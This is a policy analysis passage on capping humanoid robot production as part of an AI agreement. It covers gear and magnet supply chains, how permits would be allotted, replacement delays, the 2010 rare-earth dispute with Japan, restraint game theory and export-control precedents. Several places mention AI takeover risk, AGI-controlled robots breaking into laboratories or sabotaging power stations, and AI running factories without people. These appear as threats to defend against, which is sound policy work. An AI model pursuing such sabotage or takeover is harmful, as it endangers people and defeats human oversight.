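How far robot production under a cap could outgrow today's gear makers depends partly on how many gears they now make. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 12 million strain-wave gears a year. That looks too high, because combined with QYResearch's estimate of $530 million in sales, it implies an average price of $44, about half of what Laifual, one of the cheaper makers, charges. Dividing the value of the world market for strain-wave gears in robots, as given in Laifual's prospectus, by the average Chinese price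 gives around 3.5 million gears. The table uses both figures and assumes 20 strain-wave gears per humanoid.

| Humanoids built in a year | Gears needed | Multiple of output, if 12 million a year | Multiple of output, if 3.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 million | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 0.8 | 3 |
| 5 million | 100 million | 8 | 29 |
| 80 million | 1.6 billion | 133 | 457 |

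Making 1.6 billion gears a year would take 2,000 times the output Laifual plans to reach after expanding. Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least quadruple by 2030, and that a surge in demand could raise it 10–30 times. Thirty times their figure for strain-wave gears is 360 million, still far short of 1.6 billion. They don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which would speed up production later.

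Nobody knows who would own the missing plants. Today's gear makers might build them, or carmakers and robot companies might make their own gears. Denain and Rivière point out that many companies could enter, because a reducer factory needs no clean rooms and works to micrometres rather than the nanometres of a chip factory. An inspection system designed for about ten gear makers might have to cover hundreds by 2032.

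Today's industry is a better guide for caps below about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers could support no more than that, even if robot makers bought all of it. A government that set a cap of 100,000 now could start with the existing gear makers and register each new factory as it opened. If it started later, it would have to search for factories that were already running.

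An early cap has a different problem because most precision gears still go into industrial arms. A cap on humanoids would therefore depend on buyers using their gears as declared, and a company licensed to make both products could move gears from one to the other. Extending the cap to arms would close that gap but would directly affect car and electronics factories.

### Dividing the permits

Plan A allots 35% of robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to the rest of the world, according to Hamamoto. If the American 80 million is 35% of the total, the world cap is about 229 million. China would get 46 million and all other countries 103 million.

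No simple rule produces those shares. Dividing permits by population would give China about 17% and the United States 4%, or roughly 39 million and 10 million robots. Dividing them by recent purchases would favour China far more. China already buys most of the world's new industrial robots and humanoids, so it would have little reason to accept 20%. The United States would object to a rule that made China's current lead permanent.

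thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a similar objection to the whole plan, which is that China might accept equality with America in AI but not a deal that makes American superiority official. If that is right, thezvi thinks there may be no terms that both governments would accept. The reply is that both would gain a great deal from an agreement, and that earlier agreements also looked impossible until governments signed them. The scenario also adjusts the countries' shares of robots, so its authors evidently see the problem. But a share that changes over time gives each government another thing to argue about.

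Chinese factories would probably supply many of the gears and magnets for other countries' robots. China could delay shipments to keep the United States well below its cap of 80 million robots while staying within its own cap. The agreement would therefore need to guarantee a minimum supply of parts as well as set a maximum number of robots.

### Cost and timing

If a robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, as in Forethought's example, a cap would cost $240 billion a year in lost work for every million robots it prevents. Plan A still projects that the economy will grow by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who seriously doubts that such growth is realistic.

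If Pethokoukis is right, Plan A's robot cap would probably cost little, because robot numbers would rarely grow fourfold in a year. Companies would still have to deal with the permits, inspections and special zones. A cap low enough to keep AI dependent on people would cost much more, and that cost would be hardest to justify if the AI danger turned out to be small. thezvi concedes that a plan like this would have real costs even if superintelligence never arrived.

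A cap that starts in 2032 may be too late for some purposes. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. A cap meant to protect jobs would have to start before then, but one meant to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories could start later, because the first few million robots would not speed up construction much. Governments could therefore negotiate the robot cap separately from the main AI agreement, which would also keep a dispute over robots from delaying limits on AI.

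Kokotajlo now favours American regulation first, followed by an invitation to China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox support this order by arguing that Chinese AI progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. By the same reasoning, China should go first on robots, because Chinese firms make nearly all humanoids and a cap on American factories would barely change the world total.

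Governments would also have to prevent companies from stockpiling parts before the cap began. A company that expected permits to cost $200,000 could buy $1,600 worth of gears for each future robot and store them. Plan A offers cash and legal amnesty to people who declare hidden chips, and a similar offer might persuade some people to declare hidden gears. The payment would have to compete with the value of a robot that needs no permit.

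### RAND's alternative

The research organisation RAND would restrict what robots can do instead of how many there are. Its report *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (September 2025) considers what could go wrong if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, controlled robots that can move around easily and handle objects skilfully. RAND accepts that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks in many settings, so it favours specialised robots and limits on the riskiest combinations of abilities, though it finds few options without an economic cost.

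Most robots in use today lack at least one part of that combination. A welding arm is fixed in place, a robot vacuum cleaner can't pick anything up, and a remotely operated humanoid lacks the AI. RAND's approach wouldn't cover these machines, so it would probably cost less than a cap on all robots and would avoid much of the argument about vacuum cleaners.

Inspectors could check a robot's body at the factory. They could easily see whether it has legs, and the number of actuators in a hand would give them some idea of the hand's skill. Inspectors couldn't check the AI this way, because an owner can install new software after the sale. A regulator would have to either treat every mobile robot with skilled hands as if it might one day run AGI, or rely on a licence check in the robot's computer.

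Owners could also combine specialised machines. A wheeled cart can bring parts to an arm bolted to the floor, and together they can do much of what a humanoid does if someone designs the building for them. Denain and Rivière mention coordinated fleets of different robots as one possible future. Limits like RAND's could make it harder for an AI system to use a single robot to break into a laboratory or sabotage a power station. Such limits would do much less to stop AI systems from running mines and factories without people, because specialised machines could do most of that work.

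## How quickly buyers replace a part that is withheld

A robot maker that loses access to a part can find another supplier, redesign the robot or use parts it has in stock. For most parts, it would probably lose months of production. The machines that make gears and magnets would take years to replace, but existing factories could keep running with the machines they have.

### A model of the delay

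The delay from withholding a part is roughly:

delay = time to replace the part − stock in hand

Replacing a withheld part takes as long as qualifying another supplier or redesigning the part, whichever is faster. Qualifying a supplier means testing its parts until the buyer trusts them. If the buyer's stock of the part lasts until this work is done, production is not delayed.

Suppose a company builds 1,000 humanoids a month and its only magnet supplier stops selling. Qualifying another supplier would take 12 months, and redesigning the motors around a magnet that is easy to buy would take nine. The company has two months of stock, so it loses seven months of production. Suppose also that the company prepares after each threat, even if the supplier doesn't carry it out. It tests other suppliers and designs in advance, which shortens both times by a third, and buys another month of stock.

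| When the supplier stops selling | Time to qualify another supplier | Time to redesign | Stock | Delay | Robots delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warning | 12 months | 9 months | 2 months | 7 months | 7,000 |
| After one threat | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3,000 |
| After two threats | 5.3 months | 4 months | 4 months | None | 0 |

The company's growth helps the supplier, because four months of stock lasts only two once output doubles. But stock is cheap. At $60 a kilogram, six months of magnets would cost this company about $1.4 million, less than 1% of what the robots would sell for at $30,000 each. Six months of strain-wave gears would cost nearly $10 million at Laifual's average price. The main risk of stockpiling is that a new joint design makes the parts useless.

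Governments can stockpile too. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations* describes an American reserve of critical materials that would cost $12 billion and last 60 days. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that a one-year stockpile of magnet rare earths alone, for all countries outside China, would have a net operating cost of about $200 million.

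A temporary delay can still reduce the number of robots for a long time. If the whole industry lost seven months and then went back to doubling every year, its output at any later date would be a third lower than without the delay. That difference would shrink if manufacturers used the wait to build extra factories.

The model assumes another supplier has parts to sell. If every buyer loses the same source at once, someone may have to build a factory first, which could add a year or more.

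### Japan after 2010

The longest record of how buyers respond is from China's 2010 dispute with Japan. On 7 September, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* (Wang, Cook and Teixeira) describes a Japanese government survey in which all 31 companies involved in the trade reported export problems. Japan released the captain on 25 September, but delays continued into November. *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan* (Alabaster, 2010) reported on 24 November that exports had resumed.

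Researchers disagree about whether this was an embargo (see *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*). In July, China had already cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, a cut that applied to all countries, and sceptics say trade data show no clear extra drop in September. Wang and colleagues reply that the data combine cheap rare earths with valuable ones, and that even exporters with unused quota stopped shipping. The evidence for a short stoppage is strong, but the quotas probably changed buyers' behaviour more because they lasted until 2015. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that rare-earth prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. Some companies had stocks but refused to release them because they feared running out before more arrived from China.

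Japan's government responded with a package of just over $1 billion (Davis 2025, *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*). In 2011 the state minerals agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery project in Malaysia. Local opposition and legal challenges then delayed the refinery by months. Davis dates the first large shipments to 2012, while Alfaro and colleagues say production began in 2013. Japan therefore had a new source within two or three years, but only because Malaysia had approved the refinery in 2007. Quartz reports that Lynas still needed easier loan terms in 2016 to save it from bankruptcy, and that another change in 2019 gave Japan priority supply until 2038.

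Japan's direct dependence on China fell quickly at first. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, calculates from customs data that China supplied 82% of Japan's rare-earth imports in 2010 and 49% in early 2012. Some of the drop was Chinese material rerouted through other countries. Vietnam and Laos supplied nearly 15% in early 2012, although Laos had no working rare-earth mine and Vietnam was not yet producing much. If all of that material was Chinese, China's real share was about 64%.

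Industry estimates put the share higher in 2010, at 90% or more, and at 60–70% in 2025. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* cites a Japanese think tank's estimate of around 70%, up from its low point because demand has grown faster than Japan's new supply. The figures aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that most of the fall came in the first few years, with little further decline over the next decade.

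Japan also cut its demand. It imported 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2010 but only 6,100 in the first half of 2012, an annual rate 57% lower. The 2011 earthquake and a weak economy explain much of this, according to Seaman, but companies also recycled factory scrap and found substitutes, such as zirconium for polishing glass. The IEA reports that Japan's efforts to use less brought its total demand to 30% below the 2010 level.

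Patents for saving or replacing rare earths surged outside China after 2010, according to Alfaro and colleagues, who used a language model to identify them among about 30,000 rare-earth patents. Industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. This did not happen in China. In the paper's economic model, the innovation cancels almost all of the harm to other countries. Vekasi concludes that China's pressure on Japan undermined China's own aims.

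These findings support the idea that a threat speeds up alternatives, but buyers' preparation didn't last. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again after its owner went bankrupt in 2015, and resumed production in 2018. When China restricted exports in 2025, carmakers in America and Europe ran short of magnets within weeks. A supplier can therefore regain some leverage by relaxing its controls and letting low prices drive the alternatives out of business.

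### New magnet plants since 2025

Price guarantees are meant to prevent this from happening again. The main example is MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass. Besides guaranteeing its prices, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to invest $400 million in the company. MP stopped selling to Chinese customers as part of its agreement with the government, according to Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). The price guarantee took effect on 1 October 2025 (MP Materials, 2025) and paid MP $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly a third of its revenue and price support combined. By November, higher sales volumes had given MP an unexpected adjusted profit, according to *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026).

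Mining and refining have grown quickly. MP Materials (2026) reports producing a record 917 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in the first quarter, 63% more than a year earlier. At that rate, MP could supply material for roughly 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for 2.5 million humanoids with 4 kg of magnets each.

Making the magnets has taken longer. In November 2025, MP's chief executive promised the first commercial output from Independence, its Texas magnet plant, by the end of that year, according to TipRanks. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that a year later, MP expected to start shipping qualified magnets to General Motors before the end of 2026. Getting from first output to a car company's approval therefore seems to take about a year, even with the factory, the customer and the money in place. MP was also about to start commercial-scale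 production of two heavy rare earths. It plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but that depends on a second factory due to start in 2028.

Other countries are adding capacity too. The Canadian company Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet factory in Narva, Estonia, in September 2025, with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year. Australia's government has offered the mining company Iluka loans of up to A$1.65 billion for a rare-earth refinery. Lynas will reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxide for Japan, according to Caixin Global (2026).

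The IEA estimates that announced projects outside China could turn about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year into metals, alloys and magnets by 2035. That is enough for at most 60,000 tonnes of magnets, about a quarter of today's world output. Existing plants, even with planned expansions, would meet well under 20% of the demand outside China in 2035. Carmakers will therefore depend on China for a long time, but 60,000 tonnes of magnets a year would be enough for 15 million humanoids. The Narva factory's 2,000 tonnes alone would be enough for 500,000. Robot makers outside China could probably outbid other buyers for these magnets.

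Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to replacing withheld rare earths. *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals* (Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States could raise its self-sufficiency in the later stages of rare-earth production from 10% to 25% by 2035. Subsidies for new plants would cost about 1.4 times the annual value of the US rare-earth market, which is small. Price floors would work equally well but cost the government more.

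According to *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), China could weaken these projects by selling more magnets, as it did in the six months after the late-2025 trade truce. Plentiful Chinese magnets make it harder for a new plant without a price guarantee to find customers.

### What robot makers have done

American robot makers have taken at least three approaches to sourcing parts, according to The Body Problem. Tesla relies on Chinese suppliers, some of which are moving production abroad. In February 2026, Thailand approved factories for five of them, including Sanhua and Tuopu, which assemble actuators. The factories may help Tesla avoid American tariffs on Chinese goods, but they offer less protection from Beijing because they will still have Chinese parent companies and may still need Chinese magnets.

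Figure, a Californian start-up, designs its own actuators, motors, sensors and batteries. Its factory, BotQ, has capacity for 12,000 robots a year, and the company plans to scale up to 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years. Because Figure controls the design, it can change a motor without waiting for a supplier to redesign it, but it still needs a source of magnets and other materials.

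Boston Dynamics announced in January 2026 that it would develop actuators for Atlas with Hyundai Mobis, a Korean car-parts maker used to producing in large volumes. But South Korea makes only 40-odd percent of the robot materials and components it uses, and imports many reducers and controllers from Japan and China.

Export controls are only part of the reason for these choices. Elon Musk told investors that a supply chain for humanoids did not exist, so Tesla would have to make many parts itself. Figure wants to control quality and improve its designs quickly. But all three companies will find it easier to replace a whole actuator than the gears and magnets inside it. Even Sanhua and Tuopu buy many of their precision parts from Japan and Europe. Chinese robot makers have reduced their dependence on Japan by switching to gears from firms such as Leaderdrive.

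### Car factories, AI and robots that make parts

Factories built for cars might let robot makers expand much faster. Writing in January 2025, Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated what would happen if the world's car industry switched to robots, much as American carmakers switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War:

robots a year = cars a year × weight of a car × conversion efficiency ÷ weight of a robot

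Switching from making 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each, to making 80 kg robots at 50% efficiency would yield about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the switch might take less than five years. Todd intends this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that a single part, such as a sensor, could delay the whole switch.

Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car industry could make, because a press that stamps car doors can't cut precision gears. A reader of Todd's essay objects that supplier shortages stop car factories far more often than problems on the assembly line do. The reader expects robots to take 20 years to get from the lab to mass production, because companies still build comparably precise machines largely by hand.

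Denain and Rivière find that an American car plant can switch products in six to ten months, while a new factory takes at least two years in most Western countries and, at best, six to nine months in China. But the world currently makes only enough torque sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders for about the same number. Reducers would run out sooner. Most converted car plants would therefore stand idle until parts makers caught up.

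Tesla hasn't finished designing Optimus, but it has already replaced a car line in Fremont with one for the robot, as Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card* describes.

AI could shorten the design work. Materials Nexus, a British company, announced in 2024 that AI had helped it design, make and test a magnet without rare earths in three months. AI could also search for a motor design that works with a weaker magnet. The time saved depends on how much of the redesign time is spent on design work. Suppose the nine-month redesign in the earlier example includes four months of design, two of making prototypes and three of testing. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls to 5.4 months. With two months of stock, the delay is 3.4 months instead of seven.

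Robots could also help make parts, for example by loading gear-cutting machines overnight or gluing strain gauges onto force sensors. They would help less in factories that are already automated, and manufacturers would have to build the first large batch of robots without this help.

Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the whole expansion two to ten times as fast as anything in history. At that speed, a part that takes two years to replace today would take about two months to a year. Most evidence on replacement times comes from cases where human engineers and managers did the work, so it may overstate how long withholding a part would limit robot production once AI is capable enough to make people want to withhold it.

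### Tests, permits and unwritten skill

Some steps are hard to speed up, however good the design is. Testing a gear for its full rated life takes over a year. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they then need to know how the resulting damage compares with ordinary wear. They know this well for familiar steels and much less well for a new material.

Magnet factories also depend on experience that nobody has fully written down. The IEA lists practical knowledge of making magnets to industry specifications among the main gaps outside China. Few firms outside China sell the machines that cast the alloy or align the powder, and delivery can take several years. Engineers would need the furnaces before AI could help them learn the right settings from fewer failed batches.

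Permits can add months or years, especially for refineries, which produce acidic and slightly radioactive waste. Governments can waive permit rules in an emergency, so this delay may then be shorter than it was for Lynas. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee compares robots with Waymo's self-driving cars, which already work but will take years to replace most taxis because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

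### Months or years

The estimates below are judgments. They assume that human engineers do the work and that the buyer has no stock.

| What buyers lose | Likely response | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motors, encoders and cameras | Use another supplier | Weeks to a few months |
| High-end robot computers | Adapt the software to another chip | 3–9 months |
| Magnets with heavy rare earths | Redesign the motor around other magnets | 3–9 months |
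| Six-axis force sensors | Add automated production lines, or do without | 6–12 months |
| All Chinese magnets, for robot makers elsewhere | Outbid other buyers for Japanese and Western magnets | 6–18 months |
| Strain-wave gears from every current maker | Use simpler joints, or wait for new factories | 6–12 months for many humanoids; 2–4 years for precise arms |
| The most precise roller screws | Use rotary joints, or develop new suppliers | 1–3 years for designs that need them |
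| Machines for making precision gears or magnets | Develop new machine makers | 2–5 years |

Losing the machines that make gears or magnets would cause the longest delay, but it would hold back only growth in output, not current production.

If a robot maker lost several parts at once, its engineers could work on all the replacements together, and the total delay would usually be close to the delay for the slowest replacement. It could be longer if replacing one part required more of another, as is often the case with strain-wave gears and magnets.

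## Whether the supplying countries could act together

A robot maker that loses one supplier can usually find another within a year or so. It would have far more trouble if every country that supplies parts stopped selling to it at once. Together, China, Japan, Germany, the United States and Taiwan could stop almost any robot factory. But China makes nearly all humanoids as well as nearly all magnets, so a joint refusal would do little to reduce the number of humanoids made worldwide unless Beijing agreed to include Chinese factories.

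### Who could stop whom

| Supplier | What it could withhold | Who would suffer most | Who would hardly notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Magnets, refined heavy rare earths, assembled actuators | Robot makers in America, Europe, Japan and South Korea | Chinese robot makers |
| Japan | Precision gears, encoders, machines for cutting and grinding gears | Chinese gear makers that want to expand | Makers of humanoids with simple joints |
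| Germany and Switzerland | Roller screws, small motors, encoders, grinding machines | Makers of precise arms and skilled hands | Makers of cheap legged robots |
| United States | High-end robot computers | Chinese makers whose software runs on Nvidia modules | Makers that use car or phone chips |
| Taiwan | Production of the most advanced chips | Nvidia, and Chinese chip designers that rely on TSMC | Makers that buy chips from Samsung or SMIC |

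China's row is about to get longer, because the export rules it published on 30 November also cover some robot joints.

Few of these entries give a country much power by itself. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that controlling a chokepoint takes a near monopoly, not just a leading market share. His examples are the dollar, which is part of nearly 90% of foreign exchange trades, Nvidia's AI chips and China's rare-earth refining. Japan has no such near monopoly in strain-wave gears. Japan and Germany together might come close to one in machine tools, but if either acted alone, it would mostly lose business to the other.

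Foreign ownership and overseas factories make it harder to say which country controls which robot makers. The German robot-arm maker KUKA has belonged to the Chinese appliance company Midea since 2017, and Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa both have robot factories in China. The Japanese government could stop parts from reaching those factories, but it has no authority over robot arms that are already in China.

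### The builder's own factories

A chokepoint inside the country that builds the most robots restrains everyone except that country, unless it consents to limits at home. The effect on the world total is easy to estimate:

fall in world output = share built abroad × (1 − part of the loss that home factories make up)

At most 5% of humanoids are built outside China. If China cut off supplies to every foreign humanoid maker and Chinese factories then filled 80% of the lost orders, world output would fall by at most 1%.

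China's magnets could affect industrial arms more, because foreign companies made as many as two-thirds of the arms that factories installed in 2025. China's power over humanoids would also grow if Tesla's Californian factory made a million humanoids a year. For now, though, China has the strongest lever but the least robot production outside its borders to restrain with it.

Chip controls have the same gap, because they have never limited American AI companies, which own much of the world's computing power. But the United States, the leading builder of AI, is a close partner of its main chip supplier, so safety researchers would have to persuade Washington to limit chips, but Beijing to limit robots.

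Other countries have something to bargain with. Japan and Germany could slow the growth of China's gear industry, perhaps for two to five years, by withholding machines. But China could answer that threat by withholding magnets from Japanese and German carmakers, which would hurt much sooner.

### The restraint game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to limit robot production or to build as many robots as they can. The numbers below are invented to show the structure of the problem. Higher is better, and the first number in each pair is for the United States.

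| | China limits | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China would both prefer joint limits to an unlimited race. But if China limits production, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by building and only 3 by limiting. If China builds, the United States gets 1 by building and 0 by limiting. Building is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both build and get 1. This prisoner's dilemma describes what happens when a country uses a lever alone. If the United States capped production at its own factories, for example, customers would buy Chinese robots.

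The game changes if governments fear the robots themselves. A government that believes an AI takeover would harm it whoever owned the robots gains less from building while its rival holds back. Replace each 4 with a 2. Joint limits are now the best outcome for both, but limiting alone is still the worst. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its promise, then:

value of limiting = 3*p*

value of building = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

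Limiting production is the better choice for each government if it is more than 50% sure that the other will do the same. China would probably need to be surer than that, because it would have to restrict more factories. If its payoff from joint limits were only 2.25, it would need to be more than 80% sure.

That makes an accurate count very important, and today's estimates of humanoid shipments differ by a factor of two. If China had been capped at 30,000 for the first half of 2026, it would have been well under the cap by the lowest estimate and a third over it by the highest. These estimates cover public sales by companies that want publicity, and robots that someone wanted to hide would be harder to count.

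Even in the first version of the game, repeated play can support an agreement, because a cheater loses the benefits of joint limits once the other side finds out. Cheating earns an extra 1 a year until discovery and costs 2 a year afterwards. If a government values each year at a fraction *r* of the year before, and discovery takes *T* years, it does better by keeping the agreement when:

*r*^*T* > 1/3

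A patient government, with *r* at 0.9, would keep its word even if discovery took ten years. With *r* at 0.7, discovery would have to come within about three years. This assumes that both sides go back to racing as equals, which may be wrong for robots. A country that doubled its robots every year while its rival's number stayed flat would have eight times as many after three years, and might keep its lead. Inspectors would need to find the cheating before the country built up such a lead, so speed matters more here than in an ordinary trade agreement.

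### Mutual dependence as a guarantee

No robot-building country makes every part well, so each could in principle punish a country that broke an agreement by withholding parts from it. Whether this threat would be enough to make countries comply is an old question about trade in general.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that trade can give some states lasting power over others. Money, goods and data move through networks that tend to develop hubs almost everyone uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders, can collect information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

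The two effects don't always occur together. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies can, if they agree, both monitor the messages that banks use to arrange transfers and shut banks out of the system. On the internet, the United States can gather information through American companies, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off.

Beijing's licensing of magnet exports lets it refuse sales and also gives it information about foreign buyers and their products. Japanese machine-tool makers know a good deal about which Chinese gear makers are expanding. Each side therefore already has part of a count of the other's robot industry from ordinary trade, and an agreement could build on it. If both countries became self-sufficient, they would lose this information along with the power to punish.

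Farrell and Newman were arguing against a more hopeful tradition that includes the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Keohane and Nye held that dependence is usually mutual, which makes coercion less effective, and that one-sided dependence tends to fade as others fill the gaps in a network. Nye later argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to attack each other's computer systems, because they would also damage themselves.

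Events since 2025 partly support both views. China used its magnet exports to coerce other countries, as Farrell and Newman would expect. But China and the United States then both backed down in the truce of late 2025, which they have since extended. Each evidently thought the other could do it serious harm. Mutual dependence has held this bargain together for about a year, but the bargain only requires each side not to impose new restrictions, whereas a robot cap would require both to give up something they want.

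Both countries have also spent that year trying to stop depending on each other. The United States is paying for magnet plants. China has permission to buy Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced AI chip, but has ordered few of them while it builds its own chip industry, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If so, China is accepting worse chips to avoid depending on American ones in the future.

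Replacing a supplier of robot parts is probably easier than leaving the networks Farrell and Newman studied. A bank joins a messaging system because other banks use it, so a rival system has little to offer at first. A robot maker doesn't care whether other companies use the same gear supplier, so a new supplier only has to make a good gear at a good price. Mutual dependence could therefore help enforce a robot agreement in its first few years, while both sides still needed each other's parts and machines, but the agreement would need other support after that.

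### Clubs that controlled parts

Supplier countries have acted together before, most thoroughly to restrict nuclear technology, missiles and sales to the Soviet bloc.

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its original list covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuge parts, which members normally sell only to buyers that accept international inspections.

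That list missed a lot. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear weapons programme largely with industrial goods, many of them from Western companies. In 1992 the group added a dual-use list, which includes special steels, carbon fibre and machine tools. It covers lathes that can position a tool to within about 6 micrometres, close to the precision that strain-wave gears need. It also covers robots, but only those that can survive intense radiation or are designed to handle high explosives. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they are supposed to refuse too.

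The group has probably delayed several nuclear programmes by years. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings in 1987 but didn't announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, partly because it had trouble getting good materials and parts. The group's main failure was not stopping the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had parts made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member, and shipped them through Dubai. China didn't join the group until 2004, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges.

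Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also set their rules aside for a country they wanted as a partner. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India from the requirement for inspections of all its nuclear sites, although the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test.

Six Western countries and Japan started the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports in its strictest category, which covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems. A second category covers parts and materials that also have other uses, and members judge those exports case by case.

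The regime helped to end Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with backing from Egypt and Iraq. It also affected India's space programme. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia dropped a plan to share the technology for an upper-stage rocket engine with India and sold finished engines instead. India didn't put a satellite into orbit with its own version until 2014, even though its state programme was well funded and had many skilled engineers. Nobody knows how long it would have taken with Russian help.

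North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others. Because the regime treated large drones much like cruise missiles, the United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries, which bought them from China instead. In 2020 the United States began interpreting the rules more loosely for slower drones. Restrictions that had worked fairly well for ballistic missiles became hard to maintain for drones once many countries wanted them and a capable supplier outside the regime was willing to sell them.

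CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for controls on precision machinery. From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict sales to communist countries. Its three lists covered weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, including computers and machine tools. Any member could veto an exception to the restrictions.

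Soviet computers and chips fell years behind Western ones, partly because of CoCom, though central planning would have held back the Soviet computer industry anyway. CoCom's effect on machine tools is more doubtful. In 1961 the Kennedy administration blocked the sale to the Soviet Union of American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need. The United States was then the only good source of these machines. The block lasted eleven years, a long delay by the standards of robot parts, but in 1972 the Nixon administration approved the sale of 164 machines, partly because companies elsewhere were by then offering similar ones.

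The best-known violation also involved machine tools. In 1982 and 1983, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. They could cut ship propellers along nine axes at once, and smoother propellers make submarines harder to hear. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. CoCom learned of this only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it in 1985, and the affair became public in 1987.

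The machines cost about $17 million, a tiny fraction of what Western navies spent on tracking submarines. American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, the parent company's chairman and president resigned, and Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. It is still unclear how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and investigators found that firms in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. Inspectors didn't discover the sale, and a single false description on a form was enough to get four machines the size of small buildings past the export authorities of Japan, a close American ally.

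Export controls on chip-making machines show how slowly even allied governments coordinate. The United States tightened its rules in October 2022, but Japan didn't introduce its own until July 2023, and the Netherlands until September. Chinese companies used the time to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

### Centrifuges and robots

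Few governments wanted other countries to have nuclear centrifuges or long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1970s, but neither gained from more countries having nuclear weapons. Restricting sales also cost suppliers fairly little, because the market was small and buyers who accepted inspections could still get nuclear power.

Nearly every government wants robots. Countries with ageing populations want them for factories and care homes, armies want them, and China and Japan want to export them. A company that refused to sell gears to a robot maker would lose an ordinary customer in what may become one of the world's largest industries. Supplying countries would therefore be more tempted to leave the agreement as the market grew, and the agreement would exclude many countries that had done nothing to alarm anyone.

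All three clubs also denied technology to outsiders while their members kept their own missiles, submarines and computers, and many kept building more. Joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't require the Soviet Union to scrap any warheads. Coordinated restraint on robots would also require the supplying countries to limit their own production, for which supplier clubs offer little precedent.

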